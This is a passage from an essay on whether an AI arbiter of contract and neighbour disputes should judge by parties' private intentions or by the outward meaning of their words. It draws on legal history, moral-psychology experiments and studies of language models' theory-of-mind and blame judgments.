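If this history is right, it seems to support a return to intent. Judges ignored private intentions because they feared perjury, and a reliable way of detecting intentions would remove that fear. Perillo has some good evidence that these judges cared more about the truth than about keeping to the written text. American courts of the early nineteenth century usually refused to hear outside evidence that contradicted a deed, but they would hear it to prove that the deed's date was false, because refusing would have protected frauds.

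But the reform of the ban on testimony is a poor guide to what better evidence would do, because the extra evidence of intent it gave courts came from the people with the most reason to lie. The private messages that an AI arbiter might read fall somewhere between that testimony and a machine that could read minds perfectly. People usually write them before there is a dispute, so they are harder to tailor to the case than testimony.

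The judges in *Dillon* also gave a reason based on reliance, which would apply even to a completely honest witness. They objected that "minds cannot meet when one keeps to itself what it means to do", and that the plaintiff had relied on the defendant's words and acts. Perillo may be right that fear of perjury explains why courts acted when they did, but it was not the only reason they gave.

An older case is even harder to explain by problems of proof. An abbot granted a man a small enclosed field, and in return the man signed a deed giving up his rights over some common land. The deed did not say who was to receive those rights. Everybody could see that he meant the abbot, since the common was on the abbot's land, so the judges did not need a machine to read his mind. They still held that the deed had no effect.

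Contract law also has subjective tests, which courts apply with no better access to minds than when they apply objective ones. In 1628 the English jurist Edward Coke wanted people who claimed to have signed out of fear to show an outward cause for it, because fear is "internall and secret". Most modern courts instead ask whether the threat overcame the particular person's will. In a 1959 American case, an employee said his bosses had read out accusations about his private life for almost two hours, until he was "completely broken down". The court held that he had agreed to a changed contract under duress.

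If lack of proof were the main obstacle, it should have stopped the court there too. The more likely explanation is that someone who frightens another person into signing cannot claim to have relied innocently on the signature. *Reconciling Contract Law's Objective and Subjective Standards* similarly describes judges using subjective inquiries to condemn unscrupulous advantage-taking and objective ones to uphold seriousness and fair play. Perillo's history is therefore a good reason to reconsider rules that rest only on distrust of witnesses, but it does not justify holding innocent people to what someone else was thinking when they had no way to discover it.

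### Promises as acts of communication

Robert Stevens, a law professor at Oxford, thinks that neither proof nor reliance explains why courts judge promises from the outside. In *Contract Interpretation*, he compares promises with vows, such as his own vow not to have a cup of tea until he has marked five exam papers. The vow needs no audience, because it exists once he decides on it and means whatever he meant by it. But a promise to someone else is an act of communication, so nobody can make one alone in a dark room. In his view, its content depends on what the words communicated.

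Stevens rejects the defence that objective rules are more certain and harder to abuse. He argues that certainty alone can't justify an unjust rule, since a rule requiring the slaughter of every first-born child would be very certain. He also rejects the argument that objective interpretation is needed to protect people who rely on the words. Nobody can have relied on an unread will locked in a sealed box, yet courts interpret it by what its words mean to other people, just as they interpret a contract.

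He claims that ordinary conversation works the same way. Someone who says "I offer to buy your black cat for £100" has not offered to sell a white dog for £30, even if that is what he meant to say. Public meaning doesn't have to be literal, either. When the British politician John Prescott told Parliament that the government would "reduce – and probably eliminate – the homeless", everyone understood that he was talking about housing. A secret wish to kill homeless people would not have changed what he told Parliament.

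If Stevens is right, the machine has no bearing on the content of a promise. It can show that the man was thinking of the dog, but he still said "cat". Stevens cites an English rule that judges interpreting a contract may not consider how the parties behaved after making it. Later behaviour would be excellent evidence of what they intended, so he infers that the judges are not looking for intention. This is good evidence about English law, but the UN sales convention allows later behaviour to be considered.

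His stronger argument is that most disputes concern something the parties never foresaw, so the machine would find no intention to report. Ana and Ben probably never thought about who would pay if the wall turned out to contain asbestos. The *Philosophy of Contract Law* entry describes the same gap in standard contracts, where someone who clicks "I agree" without reading the terms has formed no intention about most of them. The arbiter then has to decide on some basis other than intent, and an obvious candidate is what reasonable people would have expected.

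Toomey (2026) gives the most direct reply in *Zombies, AI, and the ‘Objective’ Theory of Contracts*. Toomey treats the objective theory as a rule about evidence and argues that only people's intentions can justify enforcing contracts. Toomey reasons that if outward meaning were enough, text exchanged by two language models would bind people just as well as text written by people. Toomey doubts that such text means anything anyone cares about, and sees no reason to enforce it when nobody's intention lies behind it.

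This shows that words alone are not enough, and Stevens does not claim otherwise. He says that people are bound only by promises they are responsible for. A forged signature therefore binds nobody, but a person who carelessly signs a form with blanks in it may have to accept what somebody else writes there. A company that uses a program to buy steel could similarly be responsible for the program's orders, even though no manager had any particular order in mind.

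A better reply draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of promising, in which a person who makes a promise communicates an intention to take on an obligation through the promise itself. Defenders of intent can therefore accept that a promise needs an audience and still think that intention gives it moral weight. Stevens shows that the man's words were an offer to buy a cat, but it does not follow that the law should make him buy one if he corrects himself before the owner has done anything.

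Another version of the will theory holds that a contract turns two people's subjective intentions into a single common will, an idea that *The "Common Will" of Offer and Acceptance* finds in Immanuel Kant. On that view, the machine could not find the contract by searching either party's mind separately.

The sealed will also supports Stevens less than it first appears to. Suppose a woman with two nephews, Martin and Marvin, leaves her house to "Martin" when she means Marvin. She locks the will away and dies, and the machine confirms the slip. Martin has paid nothing for the house and changed no plans because of the will, and his aunt can no longer correct the mistake. The example shows that reliance does not explain why courts follow the words of a will. But if a court had perfect evidence of what she wanted, it would be hard to justify giving the house to Martin. The best remaining reason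 to follow the words is that people take more care over wills when they know the words will count.

Even if a machine could read minds, an arbiter would have to look for the right intention. *In re Soper's Estate* (1935) concerned a man who faked his own death, "married" a second woman and named his "wife" to receive money when he died. Suppose he wrongly believed that the second marriage was valid. By "wife" he meant his lawful wife, who was in fact the first woman, but he wanted the second woman to have the money. The philosopher Gideon Rosen distinguishes what people intend their words to mean from the legal effect they intend to produce, and suggests that the intended effect usually matters more.

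France has long had a system based on intent, at least in theory, though defenders of public meaning sometimes say such a system would be unworkable. Barnes, in *The French Subjective Theory of Contract*, concludes that French and Anglo-American courts do not reach very different results in practice. One likely reason is that French judges also have to work from letters, conduct and circumstances. The machine would probably make the results differ more, because a French judge could then enforce a shared intention that had left no outward trace.

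### An arbiter that is usually right

No real arbiter will have a perfect machine. Suppose it correctly identifies 90% of people who knew something and 90% of people who did not. Take 1,000 disputes in which the outward meaning of the words favours the listener, but the speaker says the listener knew what she meant. The machine's usefulness depends on how many of those listeners knew.

| | 100 of 1,000 knew | 500 of 1,000 knew |
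|---|---|---|
| Listeners who knew, and whom the machine catches | 90 | 450 |
| Listeners who knew, and whom it misses | 10 | 50 |
| Honest listeners whom it wrongly accuses | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong results if the arbiter follows the machine | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong results if the arbiter ignores it | 100 | 500 |

If only a tenth of the listeners knew, half of the people the machine accuses are honest, and following it produces exactly as many wrong results as ignoring it. If half the listeners knew, following the machine prevents four out of five of the wrong results that ignoring it would produce. An arbiter therefore learns little from an accuracy figure unless it also knows how common guilty knowledge is in disputes of that kind.

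The argument from proof thus still applies in a weaker form, but it no longer rules out judging by intent. Arbiters also make mistakes about how a reasonable person would have read a message, so we should compare how often each approach goes wrong and how much harm its mistakes do.

Reliance is a stronger objection to an imperfect machine than to a perfect one. A rule that takes a bargain away from listeners who knew the truth does not harm honest listeners if the machine never makes a mistake. With an imperfect machine, some honest people lose good bargains, and others may stop trusting plain words because they cannot predict when the machine will misjudge them.

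The farmer also regains her free option if the machine relies on written messages. On the day she signs, she can text her sister, "I'm only stringing him along", and keep the text in case the price rises. A machine that takes messages at face value would help her. Discounting convenient messages would make this trick less effective, but the machine would then sometimes reject messages from people who were telling the truth.

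The machine may also misjudge some groups more often than others. If it wrongly accuses 5% of honest people who write standard English and 20% of honest people who do not, the second group is four times as likely to lose a contract made in good faith. The argument from equality, which fails if the machine is perfect, would then be a serious reason to prefer the outward test, unless that test also misjudges people who write differently. The cost savings would also shrink, because the losing side would hire experts to argue that the machine was wrong.

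In the wall dispute, the estimated 70% chance that Ben knew Ana meant plaster shows how close the choice can be. Assume a reasonable builder would have read her text as an order to rebuild, so she wins only if Ben knew what she meant. If the arbiter finds that he knew, there is a 30% chance that it wrongly takes $8,100 from an honest builder, an expected error of $2,430. If it ignores the estimate, there is a 70% chance that Ana wrongly pays that sum, an expected error of $5,670. The arbiter should therefore rule for Ana if it trusts the estimate and considers only the two of them.

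The rule would also affect other builders, though. Any of them could read a customer's message sensibly, do the work and still go unpaid because a model had concluded that he probably knew she meant something else. Some would respond by charging more or by demanding signed drawings for small jobs. Others would ask the customer whether she wanted plaster or bricks, as Ben should have done before he knocked down the wall.

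## Arguments for judging by intent

A builder who asks before knocking down a wall is fairly safe whether he is judged by how his conduct looks or by what he intended. Intent matters most for people who didn't ask, or who asked and misunderstood the answer, because their conduct may look much worse or much better than their intentions were.

An arbiter can use a finding about intent to excuse, to condemn or to explain. It excuses the man who took the wrong suitcase if it accepts that he thought it was his own. It condemns Ben if it finds that he billed Ana for work he knew she hadn't ordered. It can also use the finding to help people understand what happened, without changing who pays. An argument for one of these uses may do little to support the others.

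### Blame and choice

According to the argument from desert, people should get only the blame they deserve, and they deserve blame only for what they could control. They control what they choose to do, given what they know and believe, but they don't control how events turn out or how a scene looks to a passer-by. An arbiter therefore has to consider what people knew and intended before blaming them.

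Critics object that luck seems to affect what people deserve. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, gives the example of Hal and Peter, who drive home drunk from the same bar and skid on the same snowy roads. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts. Peter kills a girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison. They made the same choice, but few people would accept a $250 fine for Peter.

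Cushman wrote stories in eight settings to find out which judgments depend on the outcome. In one, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. The versions differed in whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she believed the heat would burn it, and whether the hand was burned. Each of 640 online volunteers read eight stories and answered one kind of question about them. The table gives the share of the variation in average answers that each fact explained.

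| Question | What she believed | What she wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

People who judged how wrong Jenny's act was almost ignored whether the hand was burned. The burn had more effect on judgments of blame and punishment, but even there her state of mind mattered more. Her beliefs also mattered more than her desires. Cushman points out that it is wrong to serve a guest a cake you believe is poisoned, even if you wish him no harm, but that serving it is not wrong if you only hope it is poisoned and don't believe it at all. This suggests that an arbiter should ask what someone knew before asking what they wanted.

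Young and Saxe (2008), in *The neural basis of belief encoding and integration in moral judgment*, found a similar pattern among seventeen students, who each read 48 stories. In one, someone believes a white powder is sugar or believes it is poison, and the powder turns out to be one or the other. On a measure from 0 to 1 of how strongly each factor affected the students' ratings, belief scored 0.86 and outcome 0.65. Five-year-olds tend to give more weight to outcome. They think a person who accidentally sends a traveller the wrong way is worse than one who tries to mislead him but sends him the right way.

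Defenders of the desert argument can answer the example of Hal and Peter by pointing out that luck affects people's judgments much less when they compare a lucky and an unlucky case directly. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery described two mothers, Anna and Beth, who each leave a two-year-old beside a bath for five minutes. Anna's son drowns and Beth's is unharmed. People who read only one story judged Anna more harshly. But of 95 people who read both, 89% rated the mothers' actions equally wrong and 87% rated the mothers equally blameworthy. Only 64% would have punished them equally. So most people seem to accept the desert argument about blame when they think it over, but a large minority still want punishment to reflect the harm.

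Hindsight can also distort an objective test. In another experiment by Kneer and Machery, 566 people each read one of the stories. Those who read that the boy had drowned put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, against 47% among those who read that he was fine. The first group was also more inclined to say that his mother *should* have expected an accident. But the outcome did not significantly affect ratings of what she actually knew or believed. This gives only limited support for asking about actual knowledge, because the stories told readers what each mother believed.

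Hindsight can affect judgments about beliefs too. Young, Nichols and Saxe (2010), in *Investigating the Neural and Cognitive Basis of Moral Luck*, used a similar story about Mitch, a father who believes his son will stay out of the bath. They added a version in which the boy climbs in but comes to no harm. People blamed Mitch more in that version than when the boy stayed out. They also thought Mitch had less reason for his belief when it proved false, even if the story gave him the same reason. Being wrong added more to his blame than the drowning did. The difference was clear in a group of 19 people but only marginal in a group of 42.

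The desert argument supports excusing people from blame and condemning those who chose to do wrong. It gives no reason to cancel Ben's bill for the pipe, because he can owe $2,000 without deserving any blame. It also doesn't justify condemning people for their wishes. *When Mental States Matter, When They Don't* (Young and Tsoi, 2013) describes research in which people blamed a man for killing his wife's lover, even though attackers had forced him to do it at gunpoint, because he wanted the lover dead anyway. In other research, people blamed traders for profiting from a mortgage crisis that they had done nothing to cause. An arbiter that reads private messages will find many ugly wishes that nobody acted on, and it should not condemn people for them.

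### How far the experiments can guide an arbiter

These experiments describe how people judge, and people sometimes judge badly. In another of Cushman's stories, a runner named Brown sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing the rival is fatally allergic to them. Brown does and intends the same thing in both versions of the story, but in one the rival is unharmed, and in the other he dies because the salad happens to contain hazelnuts, which he is allergic to.

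Two hundred people read each version. The share who gave Brown no prison time was 19.5% when the rival lived and 34.5% when the rival died of the hazelnuts. In a second sample, the figures were 16% and 45%. Cushman suggests that a death makes people look for its cause, and that some of them stop considering what Brown tried to do once they see that he didn't cause the death.

A rule that lets a would-be poisoner off because his victim died of something else would be hard to defend, so an arbiter can't adopt a standard, including judging by intent, just because people tend to apply it. The character of the people who prefer a standard doesn't settle whether an arbiter should adopt it either. In *Mental states*, a review of this research, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) report that people who reason better are more likely to forgive accidents, which might suggest that thoughtful people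 judge by intent. But Young and Tsoi cite a study in which people with a diagnosis of psychopathy were unusually good at ignoring accidental harm.

The findings are more useful for predicting how people will react to a decision. Most people will probably think it unfair if an arbiter blames someone without considering what that person knew, and this matters when the arbiter depends on the parties' consent. Developers should also notice how much people's answers depend on the wording of the question. A model trained on people's judgments about punishment would probably give more weight to outcomes than one trained on their judgments about wrongness, even if the judgments were about the same stories.

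### People who don't fit the ordinary measure

Fairness is a separate reason to look at intent. Nobody should be blamed for a failure they could not avoid. Some people cannot foresee what an ordinary person would, so an outward test will unfairly blame some of them. This concern influenced the House of Lords in *R v G*, and Moran makes a similar complaint about the reasonable person standard.

Holmes pointed out that a clumsy person's accidents trouble his neighbours as much as negligent ones would. That is a good reason to make him pay for the harm, but not to call him wicked. A better objection to judging by intent is that an arbiter could instead adjust the standard of conduct to the person, as courts do for children. That works badly for an adult whose limitations fit no recognised category, but an arbiter can ask what he realised without first assigning him to a group.

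Other people could meet the ordinary standard but look as if they haven't. Suppose Lena texts her landlord in her third language, "You fix heater today or I do something." She means that she'll buy a portable heater, but he reads it as a threat, and so do his friends. If observers read unfamiliar people less charitably, a test based on how conduct looks will be harder on Lena than on a tenant who writes as the landlord does.

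Some evidence suggests that observers do this. Kupfer and colleagues describe an American study by Monroe and Malle in which strong political partisans learned that someone had broken a rule by accident or for a good reason. They reduced their blame less when that person was from the other side. In a study by Staples and Plaks, people attributed more intention and more blame to wrongdoers from another political or racial group, although the information about them was identical. The review also covers autism, but the research it describes is about how autistic people judge others, so it can't show how often others misread autistic people.

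These studies also raise the most serious problem for the fairness argument, because intent was part of what the observers misjudged. If they see hostile intentions where there are none, telling them to judge by intent could make things worse for Lena.

The answer depends on whether the arbiter uses intent only to excuse people or also to condemn them. If it uses intent only to excuse, Lena can show it a dozen earlier texts in which she wrote just as bluntly and then thanked the landlord. The arbiter might give that evidence too little weight, as the partisans did, but the evidence cannot leave her worse off than the outward test would. If the arbiter also uses intent to condemn, the misreading that made her text look like a threat can become a finding that she meant to threaten him. The fairness argument therefore supports using intent to excuse people and warns against using it to condemn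 them. Sometimes the arbiter needn't determine intent at all. For example, a reasonable landlord who had received Lena's earlier texts would have understood that the latest one wasn't a threat.

### Bad faith behind good manners

The argument from bad faith supports condemning people who look innocent but have bad intentions. Suppose a lease allows the landlord, Victor, to inspect a flat on a day's notice. Every week he sends a polite notice and arrives at dinner time, hoping the tenant will move out so that he can raise the rent. Each visit follows the lease. If the arbiter considers only whether he followed it, Victor gets what he wants, and other landlords learn that they can do the same if they are polite.

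One objection is that Victor's conduct looks innocent only when somebody examines one visit at a time. Anyone who saw forty dinner-time inspections in a row would suspect harassment, so an arbiter may need a longer record more than it needs to know what Victor was thinking.

But a second landlord, Wen, could have the same record of inspections because he is sincerely and foolishly afraid of leaks. A test based only on outward conduct has to allow both men's inspections or forbid both. It may be right to stop both, since the tenants' dinners were interrupted equally often. But the arbiter still needs to consider intent when deciding whether to penalize either man or whether one of them abused his rights. The lease lets a landlord in to look after the flat, and only Victor was using that permission to drive a tenant out.

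People condemn bad intentions even when no harm results. In Cushman's stories, people judged a failed attempt to burn someone's hand nearly as wrong as a successful one, although they blamed the person noticeably less. But people are also too ready to see bad intentions in someone they already dislike. Young and Tsoi describe an experiment by Kliemann and colleagues in which people first played a money game with supposed partners, some fair and some unfair. They then read about things those partners had done, such as breaking a roommate's lamp, without being told whether the acts were intentional, and rated the unfair partners' actions as more intentional. Kupfer and colleagues cite an older study by Alicke, in which people thought worse of a speeding driver's state of mind if he was rushing home to hide cocaine than to hide an anniversary present.

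Suffering itself may have a similar effect. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Varshney, 2026) gives equations for the psychologist Kurt Gray's theory that people who see a victim look for somebody who meant the harm. If that theory is right, Victor's tenant may sincerely believe that Victor meant harm and still be mistaken. The tenant would probably accuse Wen of malice too.

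An arbiter should therefore be much surer before condemning someone than before excusing him. If wrongly calling an honest builder a cheat is three times as bad as failing to expose a dishonest one, an arbiter should call Ben a cheat only if the probability of fraud is above 75%, and the earlier estimate was only about 50%. Often the arbiter doesn't need to decide whether someone is dishonest. It could limit Victor and Wen to one inspection every three months, which would protect both tenants without calling either landlord a liar.

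### People who have to go on dealing with each other

People who will go on dealing with each other need to predict how the other will behave, and someone who did harm on purpose is more likely to do it again than someone who made an honest mistake. Ana and her neighbour will still live next door to each other after somebody pays the $2,000 for the cracked pipe. The neighbour may care less about the money than about whether Ana knew where the pipe ran and kept quiet, and an arbiter that decides only who pays may leave that question unanswered.

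Kupfer and colleagues give this argument some support. They propose that people infer others' intentions partly to decide whom they can trust as partners. People also judge the same wrong less harshly when a friend or relative commits it than when a stranger does. But few studies have directly tested whether closeness changes how people interpret a wrongdoer's state of mind, so the argument relies more on theory than on evidence from real quarrels.

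The same theory also suggests an objection. According to Kupfer and colleagues, reading intentions is most useful to people who can choose their partners. People who can't, as is usually the case with neighbours, may do better to discourage harm whatever its cause. The review cites a 2016 study by Barrett and colleagues in which people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to intentions than people in eight small-scale societies with close kinship ties. Where groups might fight over a death, agreeing on who caused it can be safer than arguing about whether it was intentional.

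A mediator should therefore ask the parties whether they want to discuss intentions. Some won't, and age or temperament may affect this as much as culture does. Kupfer and colleagues report that people over about sixty judge accidents more harshly than younger adults do, apparently because the older group sees more carelessness in them. Someone who thinks Ana should have checked for pipes may take little comfort in hearing that she meant no harm.

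Even if both neighbours want an explanation, the mediator doesn't have to give a verdict. Telling the neighbour there is a 60% chance that Ana knew about the pipe could end the friendship, even though there is a 40% chance that she didn't know. The mediator can instead ask Ana what she knew and let her answer in her own words. If she says she had never seen a plan of the pipes, the neighbour, who has known her for years, can decide whether to believe her.

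## How accurately AI models infer intent

An AI arbiter has only the submitted record and what it learned in training, so the arguments for judging by intent depend on how well a model can work out from text what somebody knew or meant. Most of the evidence comes from tests using short invented stories and games. Recent models do well on many of these tests, but a real litigant is harder to read than a character in a story, because nobody has written down the right answer and the litigant may be trying to mislead the arbiter.

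### What theory-of-mind tests measure

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. In their best-known test of this ability, often called the Sally-Anne test, one character puts an object in a box and leaves the room, and another moves it to a cupboard. When the first character comes back, she will look in the box because she falsely believes the object is still there.

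Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested people and the models of 2023 on false beliefs, irony, hints, stories about misdirection, and faux pas, which are remarks that hurt someone because the speaker didn't know something. GPT-4 made almost no mistakes about false beliefs and beat people at irony, hints and misdirection. It did worse than people only on faux pas.

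In one story from a faux pas test, Lisa tells her friend Jill that the curtains Jill has just bought are horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 answered that the story did not make this clear. Nearly all its mistakes on the test were of this kind. But when asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 chose correctly every time. LLaMA2-70B, an open model, had outscored people on the original question, apparently because it tended to assume the speaker didn't know. It answered much the same way when a story implied that the speaker did know as when the story gave no clue.

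Those models are long out of date, but the experiment still shows how much a model's answer can depend on which question it is asked. The same model can give different answers to "Did Ben know?" and "Is it more likely than not that Ben knew?", and an arbiter in a civil dispute needs to ask the second. GPT-4's caution was not obviously a fault, since the story never states what Lisa knew and a criminal court might want that caution.

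Good scores on theory-of-mind stories are weak evidence that a model can infer what litigants intended. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers the inference of personality and mental health, but it repeats a relevant distinction. "Literal" theory of mind means predicting behaviour from beliefs stated in a story, while "functional" theory of mind means adapting to a partner as the situation develops. Doing well at the first does not guarantee doing well at the second. The survey concludes that models cannot yet replace validated psychological tests or clinical judgment when the stakes are high, though much of the work it reviews used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

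*Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) describes an arbiter's task as attributional inference, which means working back from behaviour to the intention behind it. A story writer makes this easier by deciding what each character knows and including the clues the reader needs. The file on Ana and Ben's wall would hold only what each chose to submit. Some of it might be false, and the deciding fact might be missing.

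### Stating a belief and using it

Some AI models can infer what a person knows but fail to predict how that person will act. Suppose a decorator takes a tin of paint to the till without opening it, and the paint has dried up inside. These models correctly answer that he doesn't know the paint is useless, but wrongly predict that he will complain instead of paying, even though he has no reason to complain about a fault he doesn't know about.

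*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three open models on pairs of questions like these. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what a character knew 99.4% of the time, but predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. The model must have been making a systematic error, perhaps predicting behaviour as if the character knew everything the reader knew.

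When the researchers reminded the model of the character's mental state before asking about behaviour, its score rose to 63.2%. Showing it a worked example raised that score to 66% but lowered its score on evaluating the behaviour from 26.2% to 14%. All three models were small, and Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024, so the figures probably understate what the best models can do. The error is still worth guarding against, because an arbiter could find on page two of a draft award that Ben did not know what Ana wanted, then reason on page five as though he did. Restating the finding before each later question takes little work and seems to help.

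Familiar tests can also overstate a model's ability, because its training data probably contained many similar stories. To avoid this problem, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, devised a game in which two copies of a model are each given a profession and must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. A baker and a beekeeper, for example, might see "oven", "hive", "honey" and "house". If each knows the other's job, both should choose "honey". If only the baker knows the other's job, both should choose "hive". If neither knows, the sensible choice is "house", an ordinary word unrelated to either job.

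Fourteen models played 1,260 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. Most of the others did so only 20–30% of the time when one player knew more than the other. When neither player knew anything, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless prompted to consider what its partner knew. A common mistake was to treat private knowledge as if both players had it. Apart from two Gemini models, the researchers tested only open models with up to 31 billion parameters, so the results are better evidence of a wide gap between models than of a limit on all of them.

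An arbiter is especially at risk of this mistake because it reads both sides' papers. If Ana files an email telling her sister that she wants the wall plastered, the email is good evidence of what Ana meant but no evidence of what Ben knew, because he never saw it.

Games against a computer have a great advantage over stories and lawsuits because the researchers know exactly how the opponent decides. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared 2,099 runs of models from 2025 with 251 people in two such games. In the first, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that anticipated how its own choices would change the player's expectations.

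GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned much less at first. When the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, it matched people too. In the second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted its reasoning to how sophisticated its opponents were and did better than people.

However, the scores need careful interpretation, because a model can play better without reading its opponent better. The same instruction raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions of the employer's moves were less accurate than coin tosses. After every round, the players also saw what their opponent had done and could correct themselves, whereas an arbiter rarely learns whether it was right about Ben.

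### Agreement with people about blame

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an arbiter's task. It tests whether 32 models assign responsibility as people do when several people contribute to a harm. In one story, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning inside one. A platoon leader who knows about the workers chooses that building, and a soldier who also knows carries out the strike. The model rates each man's responsibility and blame as none, low, medium or high.

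Two psychology experts rated the same people and agreed 86.8% of the time. The researchers kept only the 7,639 questions on which the experts agreed. The best model, Grok-4.3, chose the experts' exact rating on 58% of these, compared with 25% for guessing. This measure is strict, since "medium" counts as wrong when the experts chose "high". Shen and colleagues found that untrained people also have trouble sorting mental states into the Model Penal Code's categories.

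The study separates intention, which here means acting deliberately, from foreknowledge of the harm. The platoon leader and the general both acted deliberately, but only the platoon leader knew about the workers. But the study's definition of foreknowledge covers both people who foresaw the harm and people who should have foreseen it. Contract law often treats the two alike, while a fraud charge depends on the difference. So a model could agree perfectly with the experts and still be unable to tell a dishonest builder from a careless one.

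This study also uses human opinion as its standard. That makes sense for blame, which has no answer apart from what people can justify to each other. But whether Ben knew that Ana wanted plaster is a fact about Ben that doesn't depend on what two experts would have said.

### The Knobe effect

Human judgments of intent are distorted too, because people call a bad side effect intentional more readily than a good one. This is called the Knobe effect, after the philosopher Joshua Knobe. Suppose a café owner installs a stronger extractor fan so that she can cook more food. She knows it will blow warm air onto the balcony upstairs, and she doesn't care. If the air kills the tenant's plants, people tend to say that she harmed them intentionally. If it saves the plants from frost, people are much less likely to say that she helped them intentionally, although she was equally aware and indifferent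 in both cases.

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested models for the effect with 80 scenarios, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. It compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with fine-tuned versions of the same models, which developers trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Each model rated each scenario 283 times, scoring how intentional the side effect was from 0 to 10.

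| Who rated | Bad side effect | Good side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B, base | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 |
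| Gemma-2-27B, fine-tuned | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

The human ratings are a rough guide, because they come from an earlier study of 22 people who saw only 20 of the scenarios. All the models are small by current standards and date from 2023 and 2024. Even so, there was a clear difference between the base models, which hardly distinguished good side effects from bad ones, and the fine-tuned versions, which all did.

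The base models' average ratings stayed near the middle of the scale whatever happened, as they would if the models had barely understood the question, so the ratings are not evidence that base models are fairer judges. The researchers also removed almost the whole gap from three fine-tuned models by replacing the internal activity at one layer with that of the base version, which lowered scores on general tests by about one percentage point. They can therefore suppress the effect, but an equal rating for both kinds of side effect may still be wrong.

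Philosophers disagree about whether the Knobe effect is an error or part of what "intentionally" means in ordinary speech. Either way, if an arbiter asks whether the café owner "intentionally" killed the plants, the answer may partly reflect how bad the damage was. The arbiter could avoid the word and consider separately what she knew and what she was trying to do, a distinction the Model Penal Code also makes.

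### What models do with knowledge

Once an arbiter has established what a person knew, it still has to decide how much that matters. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found that models and people differ sharply on this. They gave twelve models stories about two patients who need the same kidney, testing some models both with and without extended reasoning. Patient A has always lived healthily, while Patient B has drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs. In one version Patient B knew that this could damage the kidneys, in another he didn't know but could easily have found out, and in a third he had no easy way to find out.

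People's ratings of Patient B's responsibility and fault barely changed between versions. The models' ratings were about the same for the patient who knew of the risk and the patient who could have found out, but much lower for the patient who had no easy way to find out. The models rated a patient who had been falsely reassured much like one who had never heard of the risk, whether the reassurance came from a person or an AI system.

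The models' greater attention to knowledge suits an arbiter that judges by intent, but such an arbiter should also distinguish between knowing something and being able to find it out, which the models did not do. If they ignored that difference in the wall dispute, they might condemn a builder who should have asked as harshly as one who knew the answer. Because the stories stated what the patient knew, the experiment measured how models use that information but did not test whether they can detect what someone knows.

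The models were also less likely than people to act on their own judgments. About 68% of people gave the kidney to Patient A. Models did so 9% of the time with extended reasoning and 25% without it, mostly because they chose at random instead. They also rated using past behaviour to decide as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale). That may well be the better view about kidneys, but in a contract dispute the same habit could lead a model to split the bill even after finding that Ben knew what Ana wanted. A human reviewer should therefore check that the remedy follows from the findings, as well as that each part seems sensible.

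More capable models may not solve these problems. Extended reasoning raised most models' ratings of responsibility without making them more likely to act on those ratings, and the Knobe gap was larger in bigger fine-tuned Gemma models than in smaller ones. However, losing track of what each person knows seems to be an ordinary reasoning error, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that better models make it less often.

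### When the accused explains himself

An arbiter that asks about intent will usually hear from the person whose intent is in doubt. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested how such statements affect simulated jurors. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 debatable criminal cases and the defendants' statements, and a practising lawyer checked them. Twenty models then played jurors of differing backgrounds and politics and decided the cases with and without the statement, producing 432,000 decisions.

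Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts stayed the same. The statement often made the others harsher. Fifteen of the twenty models became harsher on average, although the average shifts were at most about 0.6 points on a 15-point severity scale. Expressions of remorse made some models more lenient and had no effect on about half. A few became harsher, and some simulated jurors explained that the defendant's regret amounted to an admission.

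The match between the defendant's background and the juror's politics had a stronger and more consistent effect than emotion or remorse. That finding depends on the set-up, because the prompts told the models to act as conservative or liberal jurors, and nobody would deliberately give an arbiter such a role. The cases also had no correct answer about guilt, so the experiment cannot show whether a changed verdict was better.

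Remorse is ambiguous in civil disputes too. If Ben writes to Ana, "I feel terrible about the bill," he may be sorry about a misunderstanding or ashamed of tricking her. A rule that treated apologies as confessions would punish decent people for apologising, and parties who knew about the rule would stop apologising.

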